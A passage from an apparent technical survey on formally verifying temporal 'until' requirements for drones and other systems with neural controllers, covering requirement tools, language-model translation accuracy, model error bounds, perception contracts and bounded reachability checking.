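Engineers can avoid some of these mistakes by starting from a known pattern. The catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues combines patterns such as "P is always true" and "S precedes P" with scopes that fix when they apply. Two of the scopes are easy to confuse. For "P is true", Specification Patterns give

- **after Q until R:** always ((Q and not R) → (P W R))
- **between Q and R:** always ((Q and not R and eventually R) → (P U R))

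The second formula applies only if R occurs, although its ordinary until makes it look stricter. A drone that receives an order to hold, flies off and never gets clearance breaks the first formula but satisfies the second. The assumption about the commander creates the same problem.

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, lets engineers write rules in restricted English and translates them into formulas. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes a sentence with slots for when the rule applies, what triggers it, which component it applies to, the timing and the required response. The drone's rule might read "When ordered, the drone shall until cleared satisfy hold". Along with the formula, FRET produces a diagram and an explanation, and the engineer can edit a trace to see how the changes affect whether it satisfies the rule.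 Developers at first needed help with subtle points of meaning, but their rules followed recurring patterns and they learned quickly.

The restricted language settles several of the choices in advance. According to *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022), the rule starts afresh each time its condition changes from false to true. "Until" is weak, so if the clearance never comes, the drone must hold to the end of the period in which the rule applies. If an engineer leaves out the timing, it defaults to "eventually", so a drone that holds once and then leaves satisfies "the drone shall satisfy hold".

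Conrad and colleagues also used a theorem prover to show that FRET's formulas match the defined meaning of its sentences. This rules out translation errors, but an engineer can still pick the wrong sentence. The response and stopping condition in a FRET sentence cannot contain temporal operators, so "hold until cleared, then stay in the corridor until the target" must be written as at least two requirements.

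### Translation by language model

Language models can translate unrestricted English into formulas, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of rule. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. First-try success rates ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. For the two requirements labelled as until conditions, about 59 of 60 formulas were correct.

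Permissions were far harder. One requirement allowed manual override except under EMCON or HERO, which are military restrictions on radio emissions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were right. GPT-5 mini wrote, in effect, "always, if neither restriction is active, override is permitted next". When a restriction is active, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whatever happens to the override and does not forbid it. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true even when the system broke the rule. This is the worst kind of error for a verifier, because a system that breaks the rule then passes verification.

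Using the word "until" in a rule also makes it easier to translate. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements. In one failure, it translated "unless" as a simple "not" and left out the "until" that the sentence implied.

Models score even lower on complex formulas. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated formulas at random, turned them into English and asked models to recover them. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got about 68% of 5,900 items right and GPT-5.5 about 63%. Models succeeded less often as the automaton for the formula grew. Flawed questions caused some of the errors. After reviewers rewrote 29% of the machine-written paraphrases, average scores rose by nine to eleven points.

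When Bayat and colleagues replaced the abstract symbols with a robot's tasks, Opus 4.7's score fell to 48%. Matching words to the right atoms is hard in itself, and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also identifies it as a weakness of earlier systems. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which required the translator to use the atoms supplied with each problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no more than about 15%, and the paper's own system scored 27.8%. All these tests used models older than the best available in December 2026, so error rates today are probably lower.

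The benchmark of Bayat and colleagues does not test the choice between weak and ordinary until, because its answer key always treats "A holds until B holds" as the ordinary until and would mark the weak one wrong. Their system also translates each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. But the ordinary until again becomes "A holds until B holds", so a commander who meant the weak until would probably approve the wrong formula.

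Checking whether the drone can carry out the order does not catch misreadings either. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, an operator's instructions included "Do not enter t1 before you reach g1". ChatGPT-4o wrote "always (not t1 until g1)", with the misplaced "always" discussed above. Since their "until" requires A to hold even at the moment B arrives, this formula bans the drone from t1 for the entire mission. Their filter checked only whether the mission was feasible, and the formula passed because the drone could reach its goals without entering t1. People make mistakes too. In a later scenario, the text allows entry to t1 after g1, but the hand-written formula has g2 instead, which may be only a misprint.

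A more promising check is to show the user traces instead of formulas. Roy and Huang's method keeps a list of candidate formulas, finds a trace that satisfies one but not another, and has the user say whether that behaviour is acceptable. One question about a drone that holds to the end of its mission without clearance would settle whether the user means weak or ordinary until. In tests on 36 target formulas, the method found every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. On average it needed fewer than seven questions beyond the ten traces it started with, with up to 5.1 million candidates. However, the user in these tests was a program that always gave the right answer, and a real commander may never have considered what a drone should do when a clearance and a cancellation arrive together.

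## Modelling a system that contains a learned part

A verifier checks a formula against only the runs that the model allows. If the engineers leave strong gusts or late clearances out of the model, the verifier can return "verified" for a drone that breaks its rule under those conditions.

### What has to be fixed first

The standard model is a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the transitions each action allows, the initial states, the atoms, and a labelling function that gives the atoms true in each state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a loop with a neural controller in more detail, adding a sensor, disturbances, a step length and a number of steps. For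 the drone that must hold until cleared, the engineer has to decide at least the following.

| Part of the model | Example | How the check can miss a violation |
|---|---|---|
| States | Position, speed, whether clearance has arrived | The state omits something the rule depends on |
| Initial set | At rest, anywhere on the pad | Some missions start in the air |
| Controller | The weights of the trained network | Engineers retrain it after the check |
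| Surroundings | Equations of motion, other aircraft | The other aircraft only ever fly straight |
| Disturbances | Gusts of up to 5 m/s at any step | Real gusts are stronger |
| Orders | A clearance may arrive at any step, or never | The clearance always arrives at step 10 |
| Atoms | "Holding" means a speed below 0.1 m/s | The drone drifts off slowly |

Some disturbances change from step to step, and others stay fixed for a whole run. Akinwande and colleagues let lighting vary independently at every step, so their result also covers lights that flicker twenty times a second. This assumption is safe but makes the proof harder. For a fixed unknown, the engineer can instead add a state variable that starts anywhere in a range and never changes. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the strength of a car's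 brakes this way.

A model can treat orders like disturbances, except that a person chooses them. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues model two pilots who receive advice from a neural collision-avoidance system. Each pilot can respond with any of several accelerations, and the model assigns no probabilities to them. A commander can be modelled the same way. At each step the surroundings may send a clearance, a cancellation or nothing, and the verifier has to cover every combination.

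### The memory bit

The record of whether a clearance message has ever arrived, like the authorisation record described earlier, can be a single bit c, which starts at 0 and follows the update

c(t) = c(t−1) or message(t).

On every trace, "hold W cleared" is then equivalent to "always (hold or c)", so the verifier only has to look for a state in which the drone is moving and c is 0. If commanders can cancel a clearance, the update becomes c(t) = (c(t−1) or message(t)) and not cancel(t), and a cancellation overrides a clearance that arrives in the same step.

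The bit also reduces the number of cases to check. Over 20 steps, clearance messages can arrive in 2^20, or about a million, different patterns. If commanders cannot cancel clearance and the controller reads only the bit, only the timing of the first message matters. That leaves 21 cases, including the one where no message arrives.

The controller must also receive the clearance bit. A drone whose network gets no information about clearance flies the same way whether or not clearance comes. If clearance never comes, the rule requires the drone to hold position forever, so the drone can be sure of obeying the rule only by never moving.

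Any memory inside the controller also belongs in the state. The collision-avoidance network of Akintunde and colleagues takes its own previous advice as an input, so their model stores that advice from one second to the next.

### A learned controller with known physics

This is the easiest case, because the verifier can load the same weights the drone will use in flight. Akintunde and colleagues translate each network into an exact set of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. The translation works for networks built from straight-line pieces, and the physics must have the same form. For curved physics, they suggest substituting a network that approximates it to any desired precision. This substitution reintroduces a model error, which someone then has to bound.

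Assumptions about "known physics" can also be optimistic. In Akinwande and colleagues' simulation, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without braking, and full braking adds up to 5.40 m/s². A proof that uses these constants does not cover an icy road. Geng and colleagues use a range of brake strengths, which is more realistic but makes the set of states larger.

### Learned dynamics

When engineers have no trustworthy equations for how a drone moves, they can fit a neural network to flight data and verify the controller against that model. The result carries over to the real drone only if they can bound the difference between the model and the drone.

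Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step. Let L, the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics, be the most that one step can multiply the distance between two states. After each step, the total error is at most the new error plus the old one stretched by L:

e(k+1) ≤ ε + L·e(k), with e(0) = 0,

which gives e(k) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)). *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this bound. For a one-step error of 1 cm, it allows the following.

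| L | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 20 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 57 cm | 1.4 km |

These are worst cases, and the real error may be far smaller. But *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L above 1 as normal for chaotic systems and for robots handling objects. The bound assumes that the real and modelled drones take the same actions. In a closed loop, the controller reacts to the state, so a small error can change the action, and L has to include that reaction. A network whose output changes sharply between nearby states can make L very large.

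To show that the real drone satisfies "A until B", the engineer can check that, in the model, B holds with a margin of at least e(k) at some step k, and A holds with a margin of at least e(j) at every earlier step j. Alternatively, the engineer can add ε to the model as a disturbance at each step. With either method, a large enough error changes the result from "verified" to "unknown".

The hard part is finding ε, since nobody can test every state.

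Lipschitz arguments combine the model's error, measured on a grid of states, with a limit on how fast that error can change between grid points. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), the error at any state is at most the error at the nearest grid point plus the distance to that point times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real system. Measurements can show that the real system's constant is at least 3, say, but never that it is at most 3, so the upper limit has to come from physical knowledge. Grids also grow quickly with the number of variables, and ten values for each of seven variables require ten million tests. *From Global to Local* (2026) instead uses samples to estimate how far trajectories spread, because Lipschitz constants give overly conservative bounds, but the resulting guarantee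 is probabilistic.

**Gaussian process regression** predicts the next state with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. In *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) turn this uncertainty into an error bound and check rules that can include "until" and "bounded until". They classify each initial state by whether the real system, starting there, is guaranteed to satisfy the rule, might satisfy it, or never does.

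The bound requires a limit on the "norm" of the real dynamics, a number that measures roughly how complicated they are. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers cannot currently derive such a limit from what they usually know, and cites experiments in which a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) computes a limit with a published method, raises it to be cautious, and then checks the resulting bounds against data. This is sensible, but it makes the guarantee partly an empirical claim.

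**Held-out data.** Conformal prediction avoids both constants. Suppose engineers keep back 99 flights and sort them by the model's largest error on each. The largest error on a new flight will be no more than the 95th smallest of these with a probability of at least 95%. Bounding each step separately needs more data. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes adding up the risks from each step. Keeping the total risk over 20 steps at 5% this way means each step's bound may fail only 0.25% of the time, which takes at least 399 flights.

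The new flight must take place under the same conditions as the old ones, and an enemy who jams the radio or picks the worst moment to appear violates that assumption. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a set containing most trajectories may be far from the full reachable set. A rule that must hold on every run may therefore fail on the runs the set leaves out.

*World Action Verifier* (2026) warns that a model's estimates of its own error work where the model is already accurate but become unreliable where data are scarce. One such estimate comes from training several models and measuring how much they disagree.

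### Learned perception

In the rule "(not fire) W identified", the atom "identified" could mean that the network outputs "target" or that the object in view really is the target. As in the earlier case of the truck and the bus, proving the rule with the first meaning does not prove it with the second. Akintunde and colleagues' model can express both meanings because it stores the true state of the surroundings separately from what the agent perceives.

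Until-rules are especially sensitive to false alarms, because B has to be true only once. Suppose a network wrongly reports "target" in 0.1% of images. At 20 images a second, it processes 1,000 images in 50 seconds. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false report in that time is 63%, and one false report ends the obligation not to fire. Requiring three reports in a row helps less than it would if mistakes were independent, because a network that mistakes a bus for a target in one image tends to repeat the mistake in the next few, which look similar.

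One approach is a perception contract, which bounds the perception system's error, for example "the estimated position is within half a metre of the true one". *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) sets two requirements. The contract must allow every output the real perception system produces in the stated conditions, and the closed loop must satisfy its rule for every output the contract allows. The real system then satisfies the rule. The contract has to hold in every state the system reaches, but those states depend on the contract. To avoid circular reasoning, the analysis can start from a crude overestimate of those states.

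According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. The proof that uses the contract is rigorous, but the evidence that the perception system satisfies the contract comes from samples, so it has the same weaknesses as a bound from held-out data.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, go in the other direction by using the network's estimate to compute a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while one that used the raw estimates failed. A weapon could similarly fire only if every object in the set is the target.

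Another option is to include the network's mistakes in the model. The engineer might assume that the network can mistake a bus for a truck in at most two of any ten images, and have the verifier check the rule against the worst choice of those images. The assumption may be wrong, but it is explicit, so testers can try to disprove it.

### Between the samples

All these models advance in time steps, and a proof covers only the moments at which those steps occur. Akinwande and colleagues use steps of 0.05 seconds and speeds of up to 30 m/s, so their car can travel 1.5 metres between checks. This gap hardly matters for a car approaching an obstacle, because the car can't pass through it. But a drone at that speed could cross a one-metre strip of forbidden airspace between checks.

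A speed limit fixes this. *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism--AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that, for dynamics in general, a bound on speed limits how far the state can move in a given time. Every moment is within half a time step of a sample, so widening the strip by 0.75 metres on each side is enough.

Widening does not help when the order of events matters. If an authorisation and a shot fall within the same step, the model no longer records which came first. The engineer can use shorter steps, record exact times, or use "release" instead of "until", as with the moment of clearance.

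Parts of the system may also run at different rates. In a taxiing example from Akinwande and colleagues, the aircraft's position updates every 0.05 seconds but its steering only once a second. A rule requiring the controller to react to a cancellation within three position updates would allow it 0.15 seconds, but it might not act for a full second.

### World models built for verification

A world model predicts how an environment will change or what an agent will observe in it. For vision-based systems, it can replace the camera during verification, since no equation gives the image that a camera would capture from a given position. Researchers have recently designed world models so that verifiers can analyse them.

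Geng and colleagues' model generates one image for each state, with no random input. They train it so that its images match real ones in the pixels that affect the controller and lead to the same actions. The verifier then bounds the states over 20 steps and computes a range for the STL margin. On three simple control tasks, runs with the model in place of the camera differed from the original runs by an average of 0.07% to 0.8% of the range of each state variable, and on a simulated braking task by 4.45%. These are averages over 20 starting states, so they do not provide the worst-case bound that a proof about the original system needs. Because the model generates only one image per state, it cannot represent changes in weather.

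Akinwande and colleagues add a few inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. They test their method on a car that must stop before an obstacle, and divide the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Substitute camera | Verified | Violation found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older greyscale model | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

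On the greyscale version, the best earlier method left 38% of cells undecided. On the colour version, nearly all the undecided cells are cells the verifier had not yet reached. The many violations mostly result from the physical limits on the car's braking. With the published constants, a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop at full braking, and for roughly 32% of the starting conditions no controller could avoid the crash.

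These are advances in checking a loop that includes images, but the images are only 32 by 32 pixels and come from a simulator. The colour result also uses an easier perception network than the original benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects the substitute to the camera. They check a reach-avoid rule, and no orders arrive during the run.

Other researchers replace learned dynamics with a program. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the accepted program reproduces the stated dynamics exactly, so errors no longer build up from step to step. Any remaining error comes from the statement of the dynamics or from perception. However, *An Enclosed Mode Is a Gauge Choice* (2026) points out that when the evidence for a program consists of samples, it cannot determine what happens where there are no samples.

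*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, but it has no experiments yet. It proposes that agents keep a general world model, verify it as they learn, and track how far to trust it in each region. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data include none of the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. Existing estimates of this kind of error are conservative and often assume that the data never change. Until these estimates improve, the proposal, like any other use of a learned model, depends on an error bound that is not yet available.

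### Replacing the network with a simpler policy

Engineers can also avoid analysing a network by copying its behaviour into a simpler model. Jin, Wang and Zhang do this in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction* (2022). They divide the state space into small boxes and give each box one action. When there are only a few possible actions, they sample five states from a box and accept an action if the network chooses it for at least four of them. The result is a finite system that an ordinary LTL model checker can handle. The proofs apply to the copy rather than the network, although on four control tasks the copies earned about as much reward as the networks.

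Farooq and Iqbal (June 2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, apply the idea to teams of three to seven simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages from a learned vocabulary of 128, and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. For each drone, the researchers trained a decision tree on 100,000 of the network's decisions. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time on new data, compared with 78.2% for trees that used only the raw observations and no hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Some of these features depended on the last five steps, so the model needed extra memory for them.

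The researchers then translated the trees into a probabilistic model and checked 18 properties, and 16 met their thresholds. All five safety properties passed, including a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%. The two failures were that the team of agents captured all three targets too rarely (43.8% against a required 50%) and failed to divide up roles. Most of the properties use "eventually" or "always", and none requires one condition to hold until another becomes true.

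It is doubtful that these verdicts can be proved to transfer to the networks. A disagreement rate of 2.1% means about four different actions per drone in each 200-step mission, and a single early move can break an until-rule. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound that adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the probability of a violation. They acknowledge that this bound is useless, since no probability exceeds 1.

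The model of the other drones has a second gap, because the method checks drones in pairs and uses simulations to estimate how the rest behave. For the 21 pairs in a team of seven, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from this at 1.68 percentage points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although they write that the total stays well below it.

The better evidence comes from 10,000 simulated missions with the original networks. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them. The simulation results differed from the tree results by at most 0.6 points for the three safety properties compared, and by 4.4 points for full capture. This is good evidence that the trees are accurate for missions like those simulated. But the simulations already measure the networks' collision rate directly, so the tree proof adds little assurance about the networks themselves.

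The transfer problem disappears if the decision trees themselves fly the drones, because the verifier then checks the controller that is in use. The verifier still has to model the surroundings correctly. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues study trees meant to replace multi-agent networks, which must perform well as well as be easy to check.

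## Checking an until over a fixed number of steps

Once there is a model, the bounded until is the easiest form of the rule to check. It requires B to become true within k steps. Proving the bounded until also proves the ordinary one, because it guarantees that B becomes true. Failing the bounded until doesn't disprove the ordinary one, because a drone that misses a three-step deadline may still get its clearance at step 4.

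### Writing the rule out

A bounded until with a limit of two steps unrolled earlier into a formula without "until". For a limit of k steps, the same idea gives k + 1 cases joined by "or", one for each step at which B may arrive:

The formula A U[0,k] B is true if B holds at some step from 0 to k and A holds at every step before that one. Because k is fixed, the formula can be expanded into k+1 cases, one for each step at which B could hold: (B at step 0) or (A at step 0 and B at step 1) or … or (A at steps 0 to k−1 and B at step k).

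Hosseini and colleagues print this formula twice, correctly in a later proof but with A and B swapped in their background section, although the sentence before the swapped version gives the right meaning. An engineer who copied the swapped version for "hold until cleared" would be checking "cleared until hold". Any drone that is holding at step 0 satisfies that, even if it flies off at step 1.

### Different runs reach B at different steps

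A system satisfies the rule when every trace does, and different traces may satisfy different cases. Testing whether all traces satisfy case 0, then whether all satisfy case 1, and so on, is sound because the rule holds if every trace satisfies the same case. But this test is stricter than the rule, and it fails when some traces reach B earlier than others, even if the rule holds.

Suppose a drone flies in a straight line towards a handover zone between 3 and 4.5 km from its base. It reports its position once a minute, and its first report from 3 km or beyond must come from inside the zone. If x is the position in kilometres, A is "x < 3" and B is "3 ≤ x ≤ 4.5". The drone starts between 0 and 1. A neural network sets its speed d, which lies between 1 and 1.5 km per minute and can change every minute:

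x(t+1) = x(t) + d.

After one, two and three minutes, the reachable sets are [1, 2.5], [2, 4] and [3, 5.5] km. At step 2 some runs have only reached 2 km, which is short of the zone, and at step 3 some have passed 4.5 km and left it. The later sets lie further out, so every case fails. Yet no run breaks the rule. A drone at 5.5 km at step 3 was at 4 km a minute earlier and had already reported from the zone.

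Dividing up the starting positions doesn't solve the problem. For a drone that starts at exactly 0.5 km, the sets are [1.5, 2], [2.5, 3.5] and [3.5, 5], and the test still fails because the varying speed spreads the runs out.

### Keeping only the runs that are still waiting

To solve this, the verifier drops each run once it reaches B. It begins with the set of starting states and does the following at each step i.

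1. Remove the states where B is true. The rest is the remainder.
2. If the remainder is empty, stop with the verdict "verified".
3. If A is false anywhere in the remainder, or if i has reached the deadline k, stop without a proof.
4. Otherwise, compute where the remainder can be at the next step and repeat.

| Step | Full reachable set | Runs still waiting on arrival | Remainder after removing B |
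|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [1, 2.5] | [1, 2.5] | [1, 2.5] |
| 2 | [2, 4] | [2, 4] | [2, 3) |
| 3 | [3, 5.5] | [3, 4.5) | empty |

The method proves the rule at step 3. The remainder contains every run that has not yet reached B, so checking A there covers every run that must still satisfy A. If the computed sets are exact, the method is also complete, because any state in the remainder where A is false is the end of a real run that breaks the rule. If the sets are larger than the true ones, that state may be unreachable, so the verdict is "unknown".

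The remainder does the same job as the memory bit from the previous section, since it contains exactly the runs with no clearance so far. For a weak until, the remainder need never become empty as long as A is true throughout it at every step, although the proof then covers only k steps.

Now suppose the model's prediction can be wrong by up to 0.2 km each minute. The drone then advances between 0.8 and 1.7 km. The remainders at steps 1 and 2 are [0.8, 2.7] and [1.6, 3), and at step 3 the waiting runs cover [2.4, 4.7). Runs above 4.5 km have jumped over the zone between two reports, so the proof fails. The real drone may never do this, because 0.2 km is only an upper limit on the error.

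Capping the network's speed at 1.3 km a minute makes the proof succeed at step 4. With the error included, the drone advances between 0.8 and 1.5 km a minute. At step 3 the waiting runs cover [2.4, 4.5), which leaves the remainder [2.4, 3). At step 4 they cover [3.2, 4.5), which lies entirely in the zone. A three-minute deadline would still fail, because the slowest drone has flown only 2.4 km by then.

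The removal step is harder in real systems, which have more dimensions, because a box with one corner cut off is no longer a box, whereas an interval with one end cut off is still an interval. A tool then has to either divide the remainder into several boxes, whose number can grow at every step, or cover it with a larger box that puts back some of the removed states.

### Working backwards from B

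The same check can run backward, starting with the set of states where B is true. Each round adds the states where A is true and all possible next states are already in the set. After k rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the drone is sure to satisfy the rule within k steps.

For the drone without model error, the sets are [3, 4.5], [2, 4.5], [1, 4.5] and [0, 4.5]. The last contains every starting position, so this also proves the rule in three steps. With the error of 0.2 km and no cap on speed, the first round adds [2.2, 2.8] and later rounds add nothing. This is more informative than the failed forward proof because it shows that, outside the zone, the guarantee covers only drones that start between 2.2 and 2.8 km. Manganaris and colleagues likewise say that forward sets suit a given worst-case set of starting states, while backward sets show which starting states are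 safe.

Backward sets are hard to compute for neural networks, so most tools work forwards. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, propose combining the two directions. Forward analysis gives a set containing every state the system could be in after some number of steps. Backward analysis gives a set of states from which the system is sure to reach the goal, though it may miss some. If the first set fits within the second, the system reaches the goal. They compute the second set by starting with a box that is too large and shrinking it until one forward step from it stays within the target. They have not yet published results for the combined method.

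Their conditions differ slightly from those of an until. The forward condition allows each starting state its own arrival time, but all runs from that state must be in the goal at the same time, so the drone that starts at 0.5 km fails. The system must also avoid the forbidden states for the whole period, even after reaching the goal.

The backward avoidance condition has a more serious problem. As printed, it excludes only starting states from which every disturbance leads into the forbidden set, but safety requires excluding all those from which at least one disturbance does. The optimisation problem described later does search for these states, so the error seems to be in the definition and not in the method.

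### Moving a set through a neural network

The drone example gave the range of speeds, but the verifier normally has to compute which commands the network can produce from the current set of states. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. For each control step, the tool bounds the network's outputs, uses the system's physics to compute the states that any output within those bounds could lead to, and repeats the process from that new set.

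This loop can lose the connection between a state and the command it produces. For example, suppose a controller steers a drone towards a line by commanding a move of −x/2, where x is the drone's signed distance from the line, so each step halves the distance. If x lies in [−1, 1], the commands lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for a drone at 1 receiving the command +0.5, so it computes the next set as [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the computed set extends to about 58, while the true set extends to about 0.001.

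Wang and colleagues avoid much of this error with Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for whatever the polynomial misses. The tool can then account for the fact that a drone on the right of the line gets a command to move left. But working with polynomials in many variables often takes a lot of computation.

**Bound propagation** is the fast way to bound a network's outputs. The tool pushes a lower and an upper limit through each neuron in turn. Hosseini and colleagues extend the idea over time and show its weakness on a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. Its neurons are ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

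y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0.

The true value of z stays at 0 forever, and y₁ is never larger than y₂. But bound propagation only puts y₁ in [0, 1] and y₂ in [0, 2], and these ranges allow y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 0. The upper limit on z therefore grows by 1 at every step, so the tool can prove z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three.

**Mixed-integer encoding** is the exact translation into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables that Akintunde and colleagues also use. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input z and output y, and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a yes-or-no variable δ, the neuron becomes

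y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, these constraints force y to equal z, and if δ is 0, they force y to be 0. A solver can then search for a run that breaks the rule. A run breaks a bounded until if B is false at every step up to k, or if A is false at some step before B first becomes true. If the solver proves that no such run exists, the rule holds.

To check an until, the solver has to look for a single run that violates every case. Hosseini and colleagues give two algorithms that each check one inequality at one step, and they combine such checks to handle other bounded formulas. For an until, combining the separate verdicts with "or" would bring back the overly strict test described above.

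An exact check can need a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU neuron at every step, which comes to 640 for a controller with 64 ReLU neurons and a ten-step run. Hosseini and colleagues reduce the number by running bound propagation first. In the tiny network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no yes-or-no variable.

When bound propagation returns "unknown", its bounds were too loose to show whether the rule is true or false. Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces often helps. An exact encoding fails to return an answer only when it runs out of time or memory. When it finds a violation, it also supplies the run, which engineers can replay in a simulator. The replay is worth doing because the encoding can handle nonlinear physics only through straight-line approximations.

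### The cost of an exact answer

Hosseini and colleagues prove that bounded checks are decidable for their class of systems, meaning that an algorithm can always settle them. Checking a run of t steps requires only a finite set of linear constraints. The number of variables in these constraints grows in proportion to t, but the time to solve them can grow much faster.

They measured this on a simulated lunar lander in wind, flown by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. They checked whether the lander's tilt after t steps is always below 6, 9 or 18 degrees. The table gives times in seconds for the 6-degree limit, with a cut-off at 10,000 seconds.

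| Steps | Exact method from 2019 | Exact method from 2023 | 2023 method plus bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 6 | timed out | 93 | 73 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392 | 396 |

Progress since 2019 has been large. Hosseini and colleagues describe a roughly tenfold gain over the 2023 method at the longer horizons, but at ten steps the gain is 3.5 to 4 times, depending on the tilt limit. Bound propagation alone settled 7 of the 30 questions, all within the first three steps.

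Another experiment had two or four agents, but its rules applied only to the first, which had to reach a landmark and stay there, or keep returning to one. Checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. These rules nest "always" and "eventually", but none of the experiments includes an until that requires something to hold during the wait. The swapped formula therefore didn't affect the results, but the results also don't show how long checking such an until would take.

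### Turning the rule into a network

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, convert the rule itself into a ReLU network. They start from the STL margin, which is positive when a trace satisfies the rule. For a bounded until it is

max over i ≤ k of min(B's margin at step i, A's smallest margin before step i).

For example, a drone reports from 0.5, 1.7, 2.8 and 4 km at steps 0 to 3. At step 3 it is 0.5 km inside the zone, but at step 2 it was 0.2 km short of the 3 km line. The value for step 3 is the smaller of these distances, 0.2 km. No other step gives a positive value, so the margin is 0.2 km.

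Four ReLU neurons can compute a minimum exactly:

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x+y) − ReLU(−x−y) − ReLU(x−y) − ReLU(y−x)].

A similar formula gives the maximum, so a ReLU network that needs no training can compute the whole margin. Hashemi and colleagues attach it to a chain of networks that computes the run from its starting state, using the controller and a learned model of the dynamics. The combined network takes the starting state as input and outputs the margin. If the margin is positive for every allowed starting state, the rule holds. The formula picks the best step i separately for each run, so runs can reach B at different times.

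The strict test can fail a drone that obeys the rule when A stops exactly where B starts. For example, a drone that reports from exactly 3 km is on the edge of both sets, so its margin is 0. Changing A to "x ≤ 4.5" helps without changing the meaning of the until, since a drone that is below 4.5 km and not in the zone must be below 3 km. If the speed is capped at 1.3 and the model has no error, this change raises the worst margin over four steps from 0 to 0.1.

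Hashemi and colleagues compared an exact analysis of the combined network with a faster approximate one.

| Rule | Exact analysis | Approximate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a region and avoid two others, in two dimensions | Margin 0.0150 to 0.0161, verified in 1,167 s | Margin −0.0319 to 0.0256, undecided after 35 s |
| The same kind of rule in three dimensions | Margin about 0.0058, verified in 1,903 s | Margin −0.0308 to 0.0136, undecided after 43 s |
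| If a car gets too close to the one ahead, it restores the gap within three steps | Margin 15.9 to 38.5, verified in 260 s | Margin 11.7 to 41.7, verified in 24 s |

The fast method is enough when the system satisfies the rule by a wide margin. When the margin is smaller than the fast method's error, we need the exact method to determine whether the rule holds.

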